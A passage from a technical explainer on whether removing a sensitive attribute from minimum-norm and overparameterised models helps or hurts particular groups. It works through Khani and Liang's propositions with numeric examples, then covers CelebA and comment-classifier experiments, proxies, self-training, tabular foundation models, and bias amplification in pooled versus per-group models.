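The ratio k = uᵀΣv / vᵀΣv is the slope from regressing what the blind model misses, u·z, on the unseen part of the attribute, v·z, within the group. It is also the best attribute weight for that group. The aware model beats the blind model for the group when ŵ is closer to k than 0 is. In the three-feature example, ŵ is 1, while k is 1 for the group that varies on feature 2 and −1 for the group that varies on feature 3.

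Because ŵ depends only on the seen directions and k only on the unseen ones, the two need not agree. An attribute may be associated with higher outcomes in the training data but with lower outcomes along the directions in which a new group varies.

In a segregated town, for example, neighbourhoods A and B might house only group 1, and C and D only group 0. The features are four indicators, one per neighbourhood, so the sensitive attribute equals the sum of the indicators for A and B. Pupils in A score 10 marks above the national average, and pupils in C score 4 above it. The training data come only from A and C.

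The blind model predicts 10 in A, 4 in C, and 0 in both B and D. The aware model has ŵ = 10/(1 + 1) = 5, so it predicts 5 in B. If pupils in B score 8 above the average, their squared error falls from 64 to 9. If they score only 2 above it, their squared error rises from 4 to 9. The aware model does better in B whenever the true figure is above 2.5. Its predictions in D do not change, so only group 1's error changes. Adding a thousand pupils from A and C would not change these numbers, even though the examples would then outnumber the features, because the data would still include no pupils from B or D.

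If the training examples cover every direction, u and v are both zero, and both models predict perfectly for every group. The effect of removing the attribute in this setting therefore comes entirely from unseen directions. This fits a more general result in *Multiple Descent* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020), which proves that when a linear regression has fewer features than examples, adding a feature never lowers the part of the expected error that exceeds the unavoidable noise. When features outnumber examples, adding one can lower or raise that error, depending on how the new feature is distributed. In that paper, the new features are independent of the old ones, whereas s is a combination of the other features.

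Adding examples, like adding a feature, can raise the error. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show that this can happen in minimum-norm regression without noise, even when the new examples are correctly labelled. Suppose the true weights on two unseen features are 1 and 0, so that a minimum-norm model starts with both at 0. If a new example has both features equal to 1, its outcome is 1, and the minimum-norm fit gives each feature a weight of ½. This reduces the error in the first weight but creates an error in the second. If the features are uncorrelated, a population's risk goes up when the second feature has more than three times the variance of the first. They explain that training minimises the same measure of the weights' length whatever the data, while the error depends on how the population varies.

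### Separate causes and balanced data

Khani and Liang show that a designer cannot decide whether to drop the attribute just by knowing that entirely different features determine the attribute and the outcome. Collecting data in which the attribute and the outcome are unrelated does not settle the question either.

By Corollary 1, if there are at least four features and the true weights θ* and β* are non-zero and not multiples of each other, we can construct one training set and two test populations such that the aware model is better on one population and worse on the other. This includes disjoint causes, where no feature has a non-zero weight in both θ* and β*. The proof uses a training direction along which θ* and β* agree, which makes ŵ positive, and two unseen directions, one where they agree and one where they disagree.

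A small example shows how the outcome and the attribute can become linked even when different features determine them. Features 1 and 2 determine the outcome, with θ* = (1, 1, 0, 0), and features 3 and 4 determine the attribute, with β* = (0, 0, 1, 1). In the only training example, z = (1, 0, 1, 0), features 1 and 3 happen to occur together. The formula gives ŵ = ½/(1 + ½) = 1/3. For new people with z = (0, 1, 0, 1), features 2 and 4 also occur together and the outcome is 1. The blind model predicts 0 and the aware model predicts 1/3, which cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.44. For people with z = (0, 1, 0, −1), the aware model predicts −1/3 and the squared error rises from 1 to 1.78.

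Khani and Liang prove (Corollary 3) that disjoint causes do help in one special case: if Σ is the identity matrix, so that the group's features are equally variable and uncorrelated, removing the attribute never raises the error. This is because disjoint weights have a dot product of zero, so any positive alignment in the seen directions is offset by an equal negative alignment in the unseen ones. In the four-feature case above, such a group has a risk of 1.5 with the blind model and 2 with the aware model.

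Even when Σ is the identity, removing a feature can raise the error unless the causes are disjoint. If β* in the three-feature example were (1, 2, 2) instead of (1, 2, −2), the aware model's effective weights would be (2, 2, 2), and it would have zero error for every group. Adding examples is different, since Raghunathan and colleagues prove that extra noiseless examples never raise the error when Σ is the identity.

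At the opposite extreme, if β* is a multiple of θ*, the attribute is a rescaled version of the outcome, and the aware model is never worse for any group.

Corollary 2 concerns the recorded values of the attribute and the outcome. Let S and Y be the lists of these values in the training data, and let Z be the matrix with one training example in each row. The attribute's weight can be written as

ŵ = Sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Y / (1 + Sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹S).

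The matrix ZZᵀ contains the dot products between training examples, so the weight depends on the other features as well as on S and Y. Khani and Liang take any S and Y that are not multiples of each other and construct the other features for a training set and two test sets, all with the same S and Y. The aware model has the lower error on one test set and the higher error on the other.

In the paper's worked example, θ* = (1, 0, 1, 0) and β* = (1, 1, −1, −1). The attribute is 1 for everyone and the outcome is 1 for half of them, in both training and testing. The blind model's weights are (1, 0, 0, 0). The aware model has weights (2/3, −1/3, 0, 0) on the features and 1/3 on the attribute, which is equivalent to weights of (1, 0, −1/3, −1/3) on the features alone. The table adds a second test set with the same attributes and outcomes, on which the result reverses.

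| Data | z | s | y | Blind prediction | Aware prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Khani and Liang's test set | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Khani and Liang's test set | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Second test set | (0, −2, 1, −4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second test set | (−1, −1, 1, −4) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

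On Khani and Liang's test set, the mean squared error is 0.5 for the blind model and 0.94 for the aware model. On the second test set, it is 1 for the blind model and 0 for the aware model. Someone who looked only at the attribute and the outcome could not tell the two test sets apart.

This example is a special case because the attribute never varies, so it acts as a constant term. If both models had an ordinary unpenalised intercept, the attribute would get no weight and the two models would be identical. But the corollary does not depend on the attribute being constant. Suppose a perfectly balanced training set has four examples, one for each combination of s = ±1 and y = ±1. Each example has its own feature, with value 1 if s and y agree and 2 if they disagree, and all the remaining features are zero. The attribute's weight is then 3/7, with or without an intercept. A feature with value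 1 needs a larger weight than a feature with value 2 to contribute the same amount to a prediction, so using the attribute for part of the prediction shortens the weight vector more in the examples where s and y agree.

### Changing the attribute while the features stay fixed

Only the aware model's predictions respond to the attribute, regardless of what happens to average error. Khani and Liang measure this with "robust error". For each person, they hold z fixed, let s take any value in an allowed range, and record the largest squared error. Robust error is the average of these worst cases, and for the blind model it equals ordinary error.

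Proposition 2 states that the aware model's robust error is never lower than the blind model's. If no feature vector is longer than γ, the attribute cannot go outside the range from −γ‖β*‖ to γ‖β*‖, and the proposition allows every value in that range. To prove it, set the attribute to s′ = β*ᵀΠz. The aware model's prediction becomes

(Πθ* − ŵΠβ*)·z + ŵβ*ᵀΠz = (Πθ*)·z,

which is the blind model's prediction. (The paper's proof has I − Π in place of Π in s′, another misprint.) Projection cannot lengthen a vector, so s′ is inside the allowed range. For every person, then, some allowed value of the attribute makes the aware model exactly as wrong as the blind one, and the worst value is at least as bad.

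The gap can be large even for a group whose outcomes the aware model predicts perfectly. In the three-feature example, someone with z = (0, 1, 0) has y = 2 and s = 2, and the aware model correctly predicts 2. If γ = 1, the allowed range is −3 to 3. Setting s to −3 changes the prediction to −3 and raises the squared error from 0 to 25. The blind model's squared error for this person is 4 regardless of s.

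The proposition depends on the wide range of s and can fail if s can only be 0 or 1, as is often the case for race or sex in a dataset. Let θ* = (10, −6) and β* = (1, −1), with one training example z = (1, 0), so that y = 10 and s = 1. A new person with z = (3, 2) also has s = 1, and a true outcome of 18. The blind model predicts 30, for a squared error of 144. The aware model predicts 20 with s = 1 and 15 with s = 0, so its worst squared error is 9. With two codes, the inequality still always holds if s′ lies between 0 and 1 for every person (here it is 3), because the squared error at one of the two codes is then at least as large as at s′.

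If the other features fully determine the attribute, two people with the same z must also have the same s. Robust error therefore measures how a model responds to its input, for instance when a clerk enters the wrong code for s, rather than how it would treat a person who could exist.

### Noise in the outcome

The theory assumes that outcomes contain no noise. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) studies minimum-norm models trained on noisy outcomes and tested on a population whose features vary differently. If the same true weights hold in both populations, the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise comes partly from unseen directions, as in Proposition 1, and partly from noise that the model fitted during training. The paper's bounds on the error from fitted noise scale each direction's contribution by how much the new population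 varies along it compared with the training population. The same fitted noise therefore adds more error for a group that varies more along some direction than the training population did.

In the three-feature example, suppose the training outcome is 2 + ε, where ε has mean 0 and variance σ². The blind model's weights become (2 + ε, 0, 0). The aware model's effective weights become (2 + ε, 2 + ε, −2 − ε), because the noise changes the attribute's weight and, through it, the effective weights on the unseen features. For the group that varies only on feature 2, the aware model's risk rises from 0 to σ²Σ₂₂, not counting noise in the new outcomes. The blind model's risk is still 4Σ₂₂, so the aware model is better for this group only if σ² is below 4.

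More generally, both models fit the same noise in the seen directions, but only the aware model spreads some of it beyond them. If a group's seen and unseen features are unrelated, noise in the training outcomes can only raise the aware model's error on that group relative to the other model's. If the features are related, the noise can also lower that relative error.

### Exact dependence on the other features

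The assumption that s = β*·z is hard to check. When there are more features than training examples, and no example is a linear combination of the others, some set of weights reproduces any attribute values exactly, even random ones. A perfect fit on the training data is therefore no evidence that the features determine the attribute for new people.

If the other features do not fully determine the attribute, the aware model has an additional error. Suppose that for new people s = β*·z + r, where r has mean 0 and is unrelated to the features and the outcome. The aware model's risk increases by ŵ² times the variance of r. In the three-feature example, with the same training point, this raises the feature-2 group's risk from 0 to Var(r). If r carries information about the outcome, the attribute can be useful however much data there is, as it was with noisy features. Khani and Liang leave noisy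 attributes to future work.

### Scale and coding

The minimum-norm solution depends on the units of every feature, including the attribute. Suppose that a designer multiplies the attribute by c before training. Per unit of the original attribute, its weight becomes

θ*ᵀΠβ* / (1/c² + β*ᵀΠβ*).

When c is large, a small weight on the attribute has a big effect, and a c close to zero makes the aware model almost blind. The next table applies this to the three-feature example, for groups that vary on one unseen feature with variance 1.

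| Multiplier c | Weight per original unit of s | Risk, feature-2 group | Risk, feature-3 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| ½ | 0.4 | 1.44 | 7.84 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.44 | 27.04 |
| Very large | 2 | 4 | 36 |

The aware model's perfect score for the feature-2 group thus depends on an arbitrary choice of units for the attribute. With a very large multiplier on the attribute, using it gives that group no advantage and makes the other group's risk nine times the blind model's. Proposition 1 holds after any rescaling, but rescaling changes the values of θ*, β* and Π, so the proposition can give a different answer for the same people. Designers do choose the attribute's scale in practice. In the experiment described in the Stanford AI Lab post, the researchers tuned a multiplier on the attribute.

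Group size matters too when the attribute has two codes. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, analyse ridge regression with features that are uncorrelated in the training data. If q is the share of people with code 1, the ridge penalty multiplies the attribute's true coefficient by

nq(1 − q) / (nq(1 − q) + λ).

With n = 100 and λ = 25, the model keeps 50% of the coefficient when the groups are equally large, but only 26% when one group makes up 10% of the data. Dividing the attribute by its standard deviation removes the dependence on group size, so the model keeps 80% in both cases, but the estimated coefficient then varies more from sample to sample.

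Which group gets code 1 can affect the predictions, because Khani and Liang's models have no intercept. In the segregated town, the aware model predicted 5 in neighbourhood B and 0 in D. Swapping the codes changes these predictions to 0 in B and 2 in D. Larsson and Wallin note that swapping the codes makes no difference to most of their results as long as the model includes an intercept. In the town, adding an unpenalised intercept also stops the predictions from depending on the coding. The blind model then predicts 7 in both unseen neighbourhoods, the average of A and C, while the aware model predicts 8 in B and 6 in D under either coding.

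## Removing a feature from image and comment classifiers

According to the linear theory, removing an attribute when training data are scarce can raise one group's error while lowering another's. To see whether this happens outside the theory's assumptions, Khani and Liang trained small classifiers on handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and Wikipedia comments. A classifier predicts a category instead of a number, so they measured accuracy, the share of correct predictions. They removed a second digit's label, whether a celebrity wears earrings, and identity terms such as "gay" and "Chinese". Wearing earrings is not a protected attribute, but it is probably a proxy for sex in the celebrity photographs.

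### The data and the models

Double-MNIST is built from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Khani and Liang placed a second image to the right of each one, showing the same digit 90% of the time. The task is to identify the left digit, and the aware model also receives the right digit's label. The outcome (the left digit) and the attribute (the right digit) therefore depend on different pixels, as in the theory's case of disjoint causes.

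The photographs come from CelebA, a dataset that lists 40 attributes for each picture. The task is to predict whether the person wears lipstick, and the aware model is also told whether the person wears earrings. The Stanford AI Lab post reports that people with earrings are almost five times as likely to wear lipstick as not, while people without earrings are almost twice as likely not to wear it.

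Both image tasks used a two-layer neural network with 128 hidden units, 1,000 labelled examples and 10,000 test images. A pair of MNIST images has 1,568 pixels, so the network's first layer alone has about 200,000 weights, or 200 per labelled example.

Khani and Liang started with 160,000 comments that human raters had marked as toxic or harmless. They chose 17 identity terms that each appear at least 30 times in both categories, and kept the roughly 11,000 comments containing any of them. They trained a logistic regression on word frequencies, using 500 labelled comments. For the blind version, they replaced every identity term with the same placeholder. Logistic regression draws a linear boundary between the categories, so only the image experiments test non-linear models.

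### Lower accuracy overall, higher accuracy in the worst-served groups

The table gives average percentage accuracy over 50 runs. In the last column, an aware model's prediction counts as correct only if it stays correct for every value of the attribute, with the other features fixed.

| Group | Share of data | Aware | Blind | Aware, worst attribute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST, all | 100 | 92.7 | 92.1 | 47.3 |
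| Same digit twice | 90 | 96.6 | 94.8 | 49.6 |
| Two different digits | 10 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 24.4 |
| CelebA, all | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 66.7 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 58.7 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 33.3 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 79.6 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 76.4 |
| Comments, all | 100 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 74.9 |

Removing the attribute lowered overall accuracy on all three datasets by about one point or less, but the changes within groups were much larger. In every 1,000 celebrity photographs, the model without the attribute made about 35 more errors on people who wore both items or neither, and about 25 fewer on people who wore only one. The accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 62 points to 26 for the photographs, and from 43 to 31 for the digits.

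Removing the feature affected groups very unequally, as the paper's title, *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, suggests. The title does not mention that the largest gains went to the groups with the lowest accuracy.

The four CelebA groups combine the attribute with the outcome, however, and comparing people by earrings alone gives a different result. When the groups are weighted by size, the aware model is 84.1% accurate for people with earrings and 83.3% for people without, while the blind model is 79.7% and 83.1% accurate, respectively. Almost all the loss in accuracy is among people with earrings, and the gap between wearers and non-wearers grows from less than one point to about 3.5.

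Removing the feature brings the classifier closer to equalised odds, which compares people with the same true outcome. Among people who wear lipstick, the accuracy gap between those with and without earrings falls from 15 points to 1. Among people who do not wear lipstick, it falls from 52 points to 23. The aware model predicts lipstick for 90% of earring wearers, although only 82% of them wear it, so it is right about most earring wearers but often wrong about the minority who do not wear lipstick.

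The worst-case column shows how much the aware models depend on the attribute. Changing the earrings variable makes many predictions wrong for people who wear both items or neither, but no additional predictions wrong for people who wear only one, presumably because the correct predictions for them already went against the earrings variable. In every row, the blind model's accuracy is higher than the aware model's worst-case accuracy, which matches the linear result on robust error.

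A shortage of data appears to explain at least the digit results. As Khani and Liang added labelled digit pairs, the difference between the aware and blind models shrank, and with 50,000 examples the network reached 98.3% accuracy. If noisy features had caused the difference, part of it would have remained however many examples there were. The evidence is weaker for CelebA, where a small network that receives a photograph as a list of pixels may be bad at detecting lipstick.

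### Comments that mention identity terms

Khani and Liang split the comments containing each of the 17 terms into toxic and harmless ones, making 34 groups. With the aware model, the share of toxic comments correctly flagged differed by up to 70.1 percentage points between terms. With the blind model, the largest difference was 28.4 points. For the share of harmless comments correctly left unflagged, the largest difference fell from 20.5 points with the aware model to 1.8 with the blind model.

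Accuracy changed most on comments containing the word "gay", falling by 40 points on toxic ones and rising by 19 points on harmless ones. A moderator who removed the terms would wrongly flag fewer harmless comments that mention gay people but miss far more abusive ones.

The ratio of toxic to harmless comments containing a term did not predict how large an effect removing the term had. The effect was small for "straight" and "young" and large for "male" and "Chinese". This fits the theory, in which counts of attributes and outcomes do not determine the effect of removal.

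Some of the lost accuracy may be unrelated to overparameterisation. A comment can be toxic with one identity term and harmless with another, so the placeholder sometimes removes information the classifier needs. The raters also appear to have been biased. They marked "username is gay" as toxic, for example, so a model that labels it non-toxic loses measured accuracy.

### Dropping one of two related features

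An organisation that removes a sensitive attribute usually keeps some of its proxies. Proposition 3 describes how the minimum-norm solution changes when the data contain several such features. Let feature sᵢ equal βᵢ·z, where z holds the other features, and let Π again be the projection onto the seen directions. The weight on sᵢ is

ŵᵢ = (θ*ᵀΠβᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ŵⱼ · βᵢᵀΠβⱼ) / (1 + βᵢᵀΠβᵢ).

Without the sum, this is the formula for a single attribute. The sum adjusts for what the remaining features already contribute along the seen directions.

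In Khani and Liang's example, the true weights are (2, 2, 2) and the only training example is z = (1, 0, 0), with outcome 2. The two additional features are s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃, which both equal 1 for this example. When a model receives both features, the minimum-norm weights that fit the outcome are 2/3 on each of z₁, s₁ and s₂. Without s₂, they are 1 on each of z₁ and s₁. The table shows the equivalent weights on z alone, and the risks for groups that vary on one unseen feature with variance 1.

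| Model receives | Weight on s₁ | Effective weights on z | Risk, feature-2 group | Risk, feature-3 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ and s₂ | 2/3 | (2, −2, −2) | 16 | 16 |
| s₁ only | 1 | (2, −3, 0) | 25 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 |

If s₂ is the sensitive attribute and s₁ is a proxy, deleting the attribute makes the model rely on the proxy 50% more. Error falls for the feature-3 group because the misleading weight from s₂ disappears, but rises for the feature-2 group because the misleading weight from s₁ grows. Deleting both features would reduce error for both groups.

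The formula implies that removing one such feature can make the model less sensitive to the other, although the Stanford AI Lab post says without qualification that the model becomes more sensitive. For example, suppose the training examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the outcome is z₁, and the additional features are s₁ = z₁ + z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 2z₂. Removing s₂ then lowers the weight on s₁ from 0.41 to 0.33. The paper limits its claim to two features whose weights are positively correlated in the seen directions, as in its example.

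Khani and Liang also tested this on CelebA by comparing a network that receives hair colour and earrings with one that receives only earrings. Their results are labelled inconsistently, with necklaces in the table's rows, lipstick in its caption and earrings in the text. The text is almost certainly right, because every figure in the "only necklace" rows matches the earlier results for earrings.

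Removing hair colour cut accuracy from 37.0% to 33.3% for people who wear only earrings and from 81.8% to 79.6% for people who wear only lipstick. Accuracy rose by less than a point in the other two groups. The loss in overall accuracy under the worst earrings value grew from 15.4 points to 16.8. These changes match the example in direction but are small.

In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a network on synthetic data to make predictions as if a chosen attribute had no causal effect. Choosing race on a law-school dataset had a similar side effect, as the predictions became more strongly correlated with sex than those of an ordinary model. FairPFN handles only one two-valued attribute at a time, and a further test confirmed that it leaves the effects of other attributes in place.

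### Robust self-training

Robust self-training is a way to find the blind model that, in the linear theory, makes the same predictions as the aware one. It needs unlabelled examples, where the features and the attribute are known but the outcome is not.

1. Train an aware model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to predict outcomes for the unlabelled examples.
3. Train a blind model on the labelled examples and on these predictions together.

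In the earlier three-feature example, the aware model predicts 2 for an unlabelled person with z = (0, 1, 0) and −2 for one with z = (0, 0, 1). A blind model that fits these predictions and the original training example must have weights (2, 2, −2). More generally, Proposition 4 shows that the new blind model makes the same prediction as the aware model for everyone if the unlabelled examples outnumber the features and cover every direction.

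The self-trained model is blind to the recorded attribute, but it reproduces the aware model's mistakes, including the high risk for the group that varies on feature 3. In effect, it reconstructs the attribute from proxies. An organisation still needs the attribute during training, so the method does not avoid legal limits on collecting or processing it.

With 50,000 unlabelled images for each image task, self-training recovered most or all of the lost overall accuracy. It reached 92.7% on the digits, the same as the aware model, and 83.2% on CelebA. On the comments it reached 89.6%, about halfway between the two models. According to Proposition 4, its accuracy within each group should also match the aware model's. The next table shows how far it moved from the aware model's accuracy (0%) towards the blind model's (100%).

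| Group | Self-trained accuracy | Movement towards the blind model |
|---|---|---|
| Same digit twice | 96.2 | 22% |
| Two different digits | 56.7 | 31% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 83.4 | 59% |
| Earrings only | 58.7 | 98% |
| Lipstick only | 84.8 | 93% |
| Both | 85.2 | 90% |

On CelebA, self-training kept nearly all of the blind model's improvement for people who wear only earrings or only lipstick. Khani and Liang note that this contradicts their theory but do not explain it. The most likely reason is that their network could not reliably detect earrings from pixels. A blind model can reproduce the aware model's use of an attribute only if it can infer that attribute from the other features. The digit results support this explanation, because the right-hand digit is easy to read from its pixels and the self-trained model stayed much closer to the aware one in that experiment.

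The recovered accuracy on CelebA came almost entirely from people who wear neither item. Some of it may come from training on 50,000 more photographs. A blind model trained on its own predictions for the same photographs would help separate the two effects, but Khani and Liang do not report one. If the explanation about earrings is right, self-training will narrow the gaps least where the sensitive attribute is easiest to predict from proxies.

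### Attribute removal in recent large models

Research on larger models has mostly examined what remains after an attribute is removed, and few studies directly compare models that use the attribute with models that don't. One exception is *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026), which used Llama language models to predict housing placements for 471 clients of a homelessness charity, with and without protected attributes in the prompt. It reports only that neither including nor omitting the attributes consistently improved accuracy or fairness. The test set contained about 70 people, too few to detect anything but large effects on individual groups.

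A proxy had a clearer effect in the same study. Lee and colleagues told a 17-billion-parameter model that a client's best earlier housing placement was the most predictive feature. Accuracy rose from 33% to 62%, but the average gap between each group's true-positive rate and the overall rate grew from 2.8 to 4.2 points. They suggest that earlier placements reflect unequal access to housing by race and sex.

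Other studies use tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN. Developers train such a network once, usually on a huge number of synthetic tables. An analyst then supplies labelled records and new cases, and the network predicts the new cases' outcomes without further training. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) tested whether this training prevents reliance on misleading features. They added an artificial feature that was positively correlated with the outcome in the labelled records but negatively correlated with it in the test data.

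TabPFN still achieved 87% accuracy on a heart-disease dataset, where logistic regression dropped to 49%. But on law-school data, TabPFN's accuracy fell to 21%, far below chance for a binary outcome. Its resistance to a misleading feature therefore depends on the dataset. The experiment measures reliance on a feature that is present, so it cannot show which groups would gain from removing that feature.

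Withholding the sensitive attribute from these models does not remove the information. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading models on 120 prediction tasks from US census data, without giving them the sensitive attribute of the people they were predicting for. They were the most accurate models tested, at about 77%, but the share of positive predictions still differed between groups by an average of 12 percentage points.

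The same paper examined the internal representations of a smaller model on an income task. A separate classifier could predict a person's sex, race or age group from these representations with an average score of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the raw features instead, it scored 0.78. Training a network to hide the attribute reduced the score to 0.54. Across the 120 tasks, this version had an average gap of 6 points, but its accuracy was only 69%.

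Trying to remove information about the attribute from its proxies can widen the gap between groups. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) adjusted every feature to remove its linear correlation with the attribute in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*. On a census income task, this nearly doubled the gap in positive predictions, from 0.14 to 0.26. The adjustment depends on a person's group, so it leaves a pattern in the data. For example, if ages are whole numbers, subtracting a different fraction of a year for each group leaves decimals that identify the group. TabPFN could recover the attribute with 77% accuracy before the adjustment and 100% after.

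Adjusting only the labelled records, not the new cases, reduced that figure to 54% and narrowed the gap. Supplying only labelled records whose group is hard to predict from their other features worked more consistently. On a standard income dataset, this cut TabPFN's gap in positive predictions from 17.0 points to 5.5, while accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.1%.

Group information can also help correct a model's predictions after it makes them. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) asked closed language models to predict both the outcome and the sensitive attribute, then built a fairer classifier from the two sets of probabilities. Leaving out the attribute predictions made the final classifier worse in nearly all cases. The attribute predictions added little on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, where the language model could barely predict the attribute. On a dataset of short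 biographies, the outcome probabilities alone predicted the attribute with 88% accuracy.

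## One model for both groups or one for each

Training a separate model for each group makes the fullest use of a sensitive attribute, because every coefficient can then depend on the group. A pooled model is trained on everyone without the attribute. Separate models can capture real differences between groups, but each is trained on fewer examples. US lenders can seldom use separate models under the common reading of the credit statute, but comparing a pooled model with separate ones still shows how pooling affects each group.

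### Large pooled models and small groups

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues compared pooled classifiers of different sizes. Each of their 3,000 synthetic examples had 100 "core" features, which encoded the label with a lot of noise, and 100 "spurious" features, which encoded an attribute with little noise. The attribute matched the label in 90% of examples. During training, they gave the small groups extra weight so that every group counted equally.

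The best small model had an error rate of 28.5% in the group where it did worst. For very large models, this worst-group error levelled off at about 55%, even though their average error was lower. The pattern was the same for networks trained to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs. Worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to over 60% for networks that fitted the training data perfectly. The group with the highest error was blond men, who were also the smallest group in the data.

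A large enough model fits every training example, so the extra weight on small groups has no effect, but training still favours short weight vectors. Such a model can memorise an example by using random quirks in its features to correct that one prediction, but each memorised example makes the weight vector longer. A model that relies on the spurious features has to memorise the 300 examples where attribute and label disagree. A model that relies on the core features has to memorise some 480 examples, because noise makes even the average of all 100 core features point to the wrong label about 16% of the time. By this rough count, relying on the spurious features gives the shorter vector, which leads to higher error for the minority groups on new data.

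By the same count, balanced data should reverse the result, since there would then be 1,500 disagreements to memorise. In the balanced experiments, large models did have the lowest worst-group error. Sagawa and colleagues also prove a version of the imbalanced result for linear classifiers. If the minority is at most one example in 2,001 and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature, a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a small model can keep it below a quarter.

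Discarding majority examples worked much better than reweighting. Training a large network on only 3.4% of the CelebA training data, balanced across groups, cut worst-group error to 15.1%. The network's average error was 11.1%, about the same as that of the best small network trained on all the data.

However, larger models do not always harm small groups. Without reweighting, Sagawa's small models also did badly on their worst-served group, so they had little advantage over larger ones. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) cites wider experiments by Pham and colleagues in which larger networks either helped the worst-served group or left it no worse off. The paper's own theory concerns regression where two groups have the same distribution of features but different true rules. Overparameterisation lowers the minority's risk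 in a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, but raises it in plain linear regression with little noise.

### Measuring what pooling adds

One group may be harder to predict than another, so an accuracy gap under a pooled model is not enough to show that pooling caused it. To separate these two causes, Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, also trained a model on each group alone. In one test they combined an easy task, telling flowers from aquatic mammals, with a harder one, telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores, using the same number of images for each. A pooled network reached perfect training accuracy on both tasks, but its accuracy gap on new images was wider than the gap between two separately trained networks. They also found wider gaps than expected between racial groups when a network estimated age from faces,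 and between household income groups when it recognised everyday objects.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, developed an exact theory of this comparison for regression. It uses three measures:

- The expected gap is the absolute difference in risk when each group has its own model.
- The observed gap is the absolute difference in risk when both groups share a pooled model.
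- The amplification ratio is the observed gap divided by the expected gap. Above 1, pooling widens the gap.

In this set-up, each group's features follow a normal distribution with its own covariance matrix. Outcomes are a linear function of the features plus noise, and both the true weights and the noise level may differ between groups. The model multiplies the d features by a random matrix to produce m new ones, then fits a ridge regression to those. This is similar to a two-layer neural network without the non-linear step, and it lets the number of parameters, m, vary independently of the number of features.

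With n training examples, the results depend on two ratios:

- φ = d/n, features per example,
- ψ = m/n, parameters per example.

The theory describes the limit in which d, m and n all grow while these ratios stay fixed. Subramonian and colleagues simulated the models with 400 examples. The results closely followed the predictions, but they varied widely from run to run where the predicted gaps were largest.

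### What the fixed-point equations compute

A trained model's risk depends on the random examples it was trained on. In the limit of large datasets and models, this randomness averages out, and a few numbers determine every group's risk. For ridge regression without random projections, one of these numbers for each group is the share of an example's error that remains after the model has trained on it. This share is close to 1 when data are plentiful, because no single example then affects the model much, and 0 when the model fits every example exactly.

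Each group's share depends on how firmly all the other examples determine the weights, which in turn depends on both groups' shares. These values are therefore found together by solving the fixed-point equations, usually by computer. Further equations then give the amount that the noise and the random choice of examples add to each group's risk. The random projection adds one more value to solve for.

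For a separate model whose features are uncorrelated and all have variance a, the equations reduce to one unknown, the effective penalty κ:

κ = λ + κφ · a/(a + κ).

With λ = 0 and more features than examples, the solution is κ = a(φ − 1). A minimum-norm model therefore shrinks its weights as if it had a ridge penalty.

### Separate models by hand

Let t be the squared length of a group's true weight vector, called its signal, and let the noise have variance 1. Excess risk is group risk minus the unavoidable noise in new outcomes. Putting κ = a(φ − 1) into the theory's formula for a separate model gives

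excess risk = a·t(1 − 1/φ) + 1/(φ − 1), for φ > 1.

The training examples cover a fraction 1/φ of the directions in feature space. The first term is the signal in the directions they don't cover. The second is the error from fitting noise.

Suppose group 1 has a = 2 and t = 2, and group 2 has a = 1 and t = 3. If the groups are equally large and φ = 2 in each, the excess risks are

- group 1: 4 · ½ + 1 = 3,
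- group 2: 3 · ½ + 1 = 2.5.

Now let group 1 supply 80% of the same total number of examples. Its φ falls to 1.25 and group 2's rises to 5, so

- group 1: 4 · 0.2 + 4 = 4.8,
- group 2: 3 · 0.8 + 0.25 = 2.65.

Group 1 has 60% more data than before and a much higher risk. If group 2 supplies 80% of the data instead, the risks are 3.45 for group 1 and 4.6 for group 2, so the larger group does worse in both cases.

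The cause is double descent, a pattern in which error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as a model or its training set grows. The peak is at the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. The next table shows the pattern for models with 100 features. Once examples outnumber features, the training data cover every direction and the excess risk is φ/(1 − φ).

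| Examples in the group | φ | Signal missed, group 1 | Noise fitted | Excess risk, group 1 | Excess risk, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 3.2 | 0.25 | 3.45 | 2.65 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
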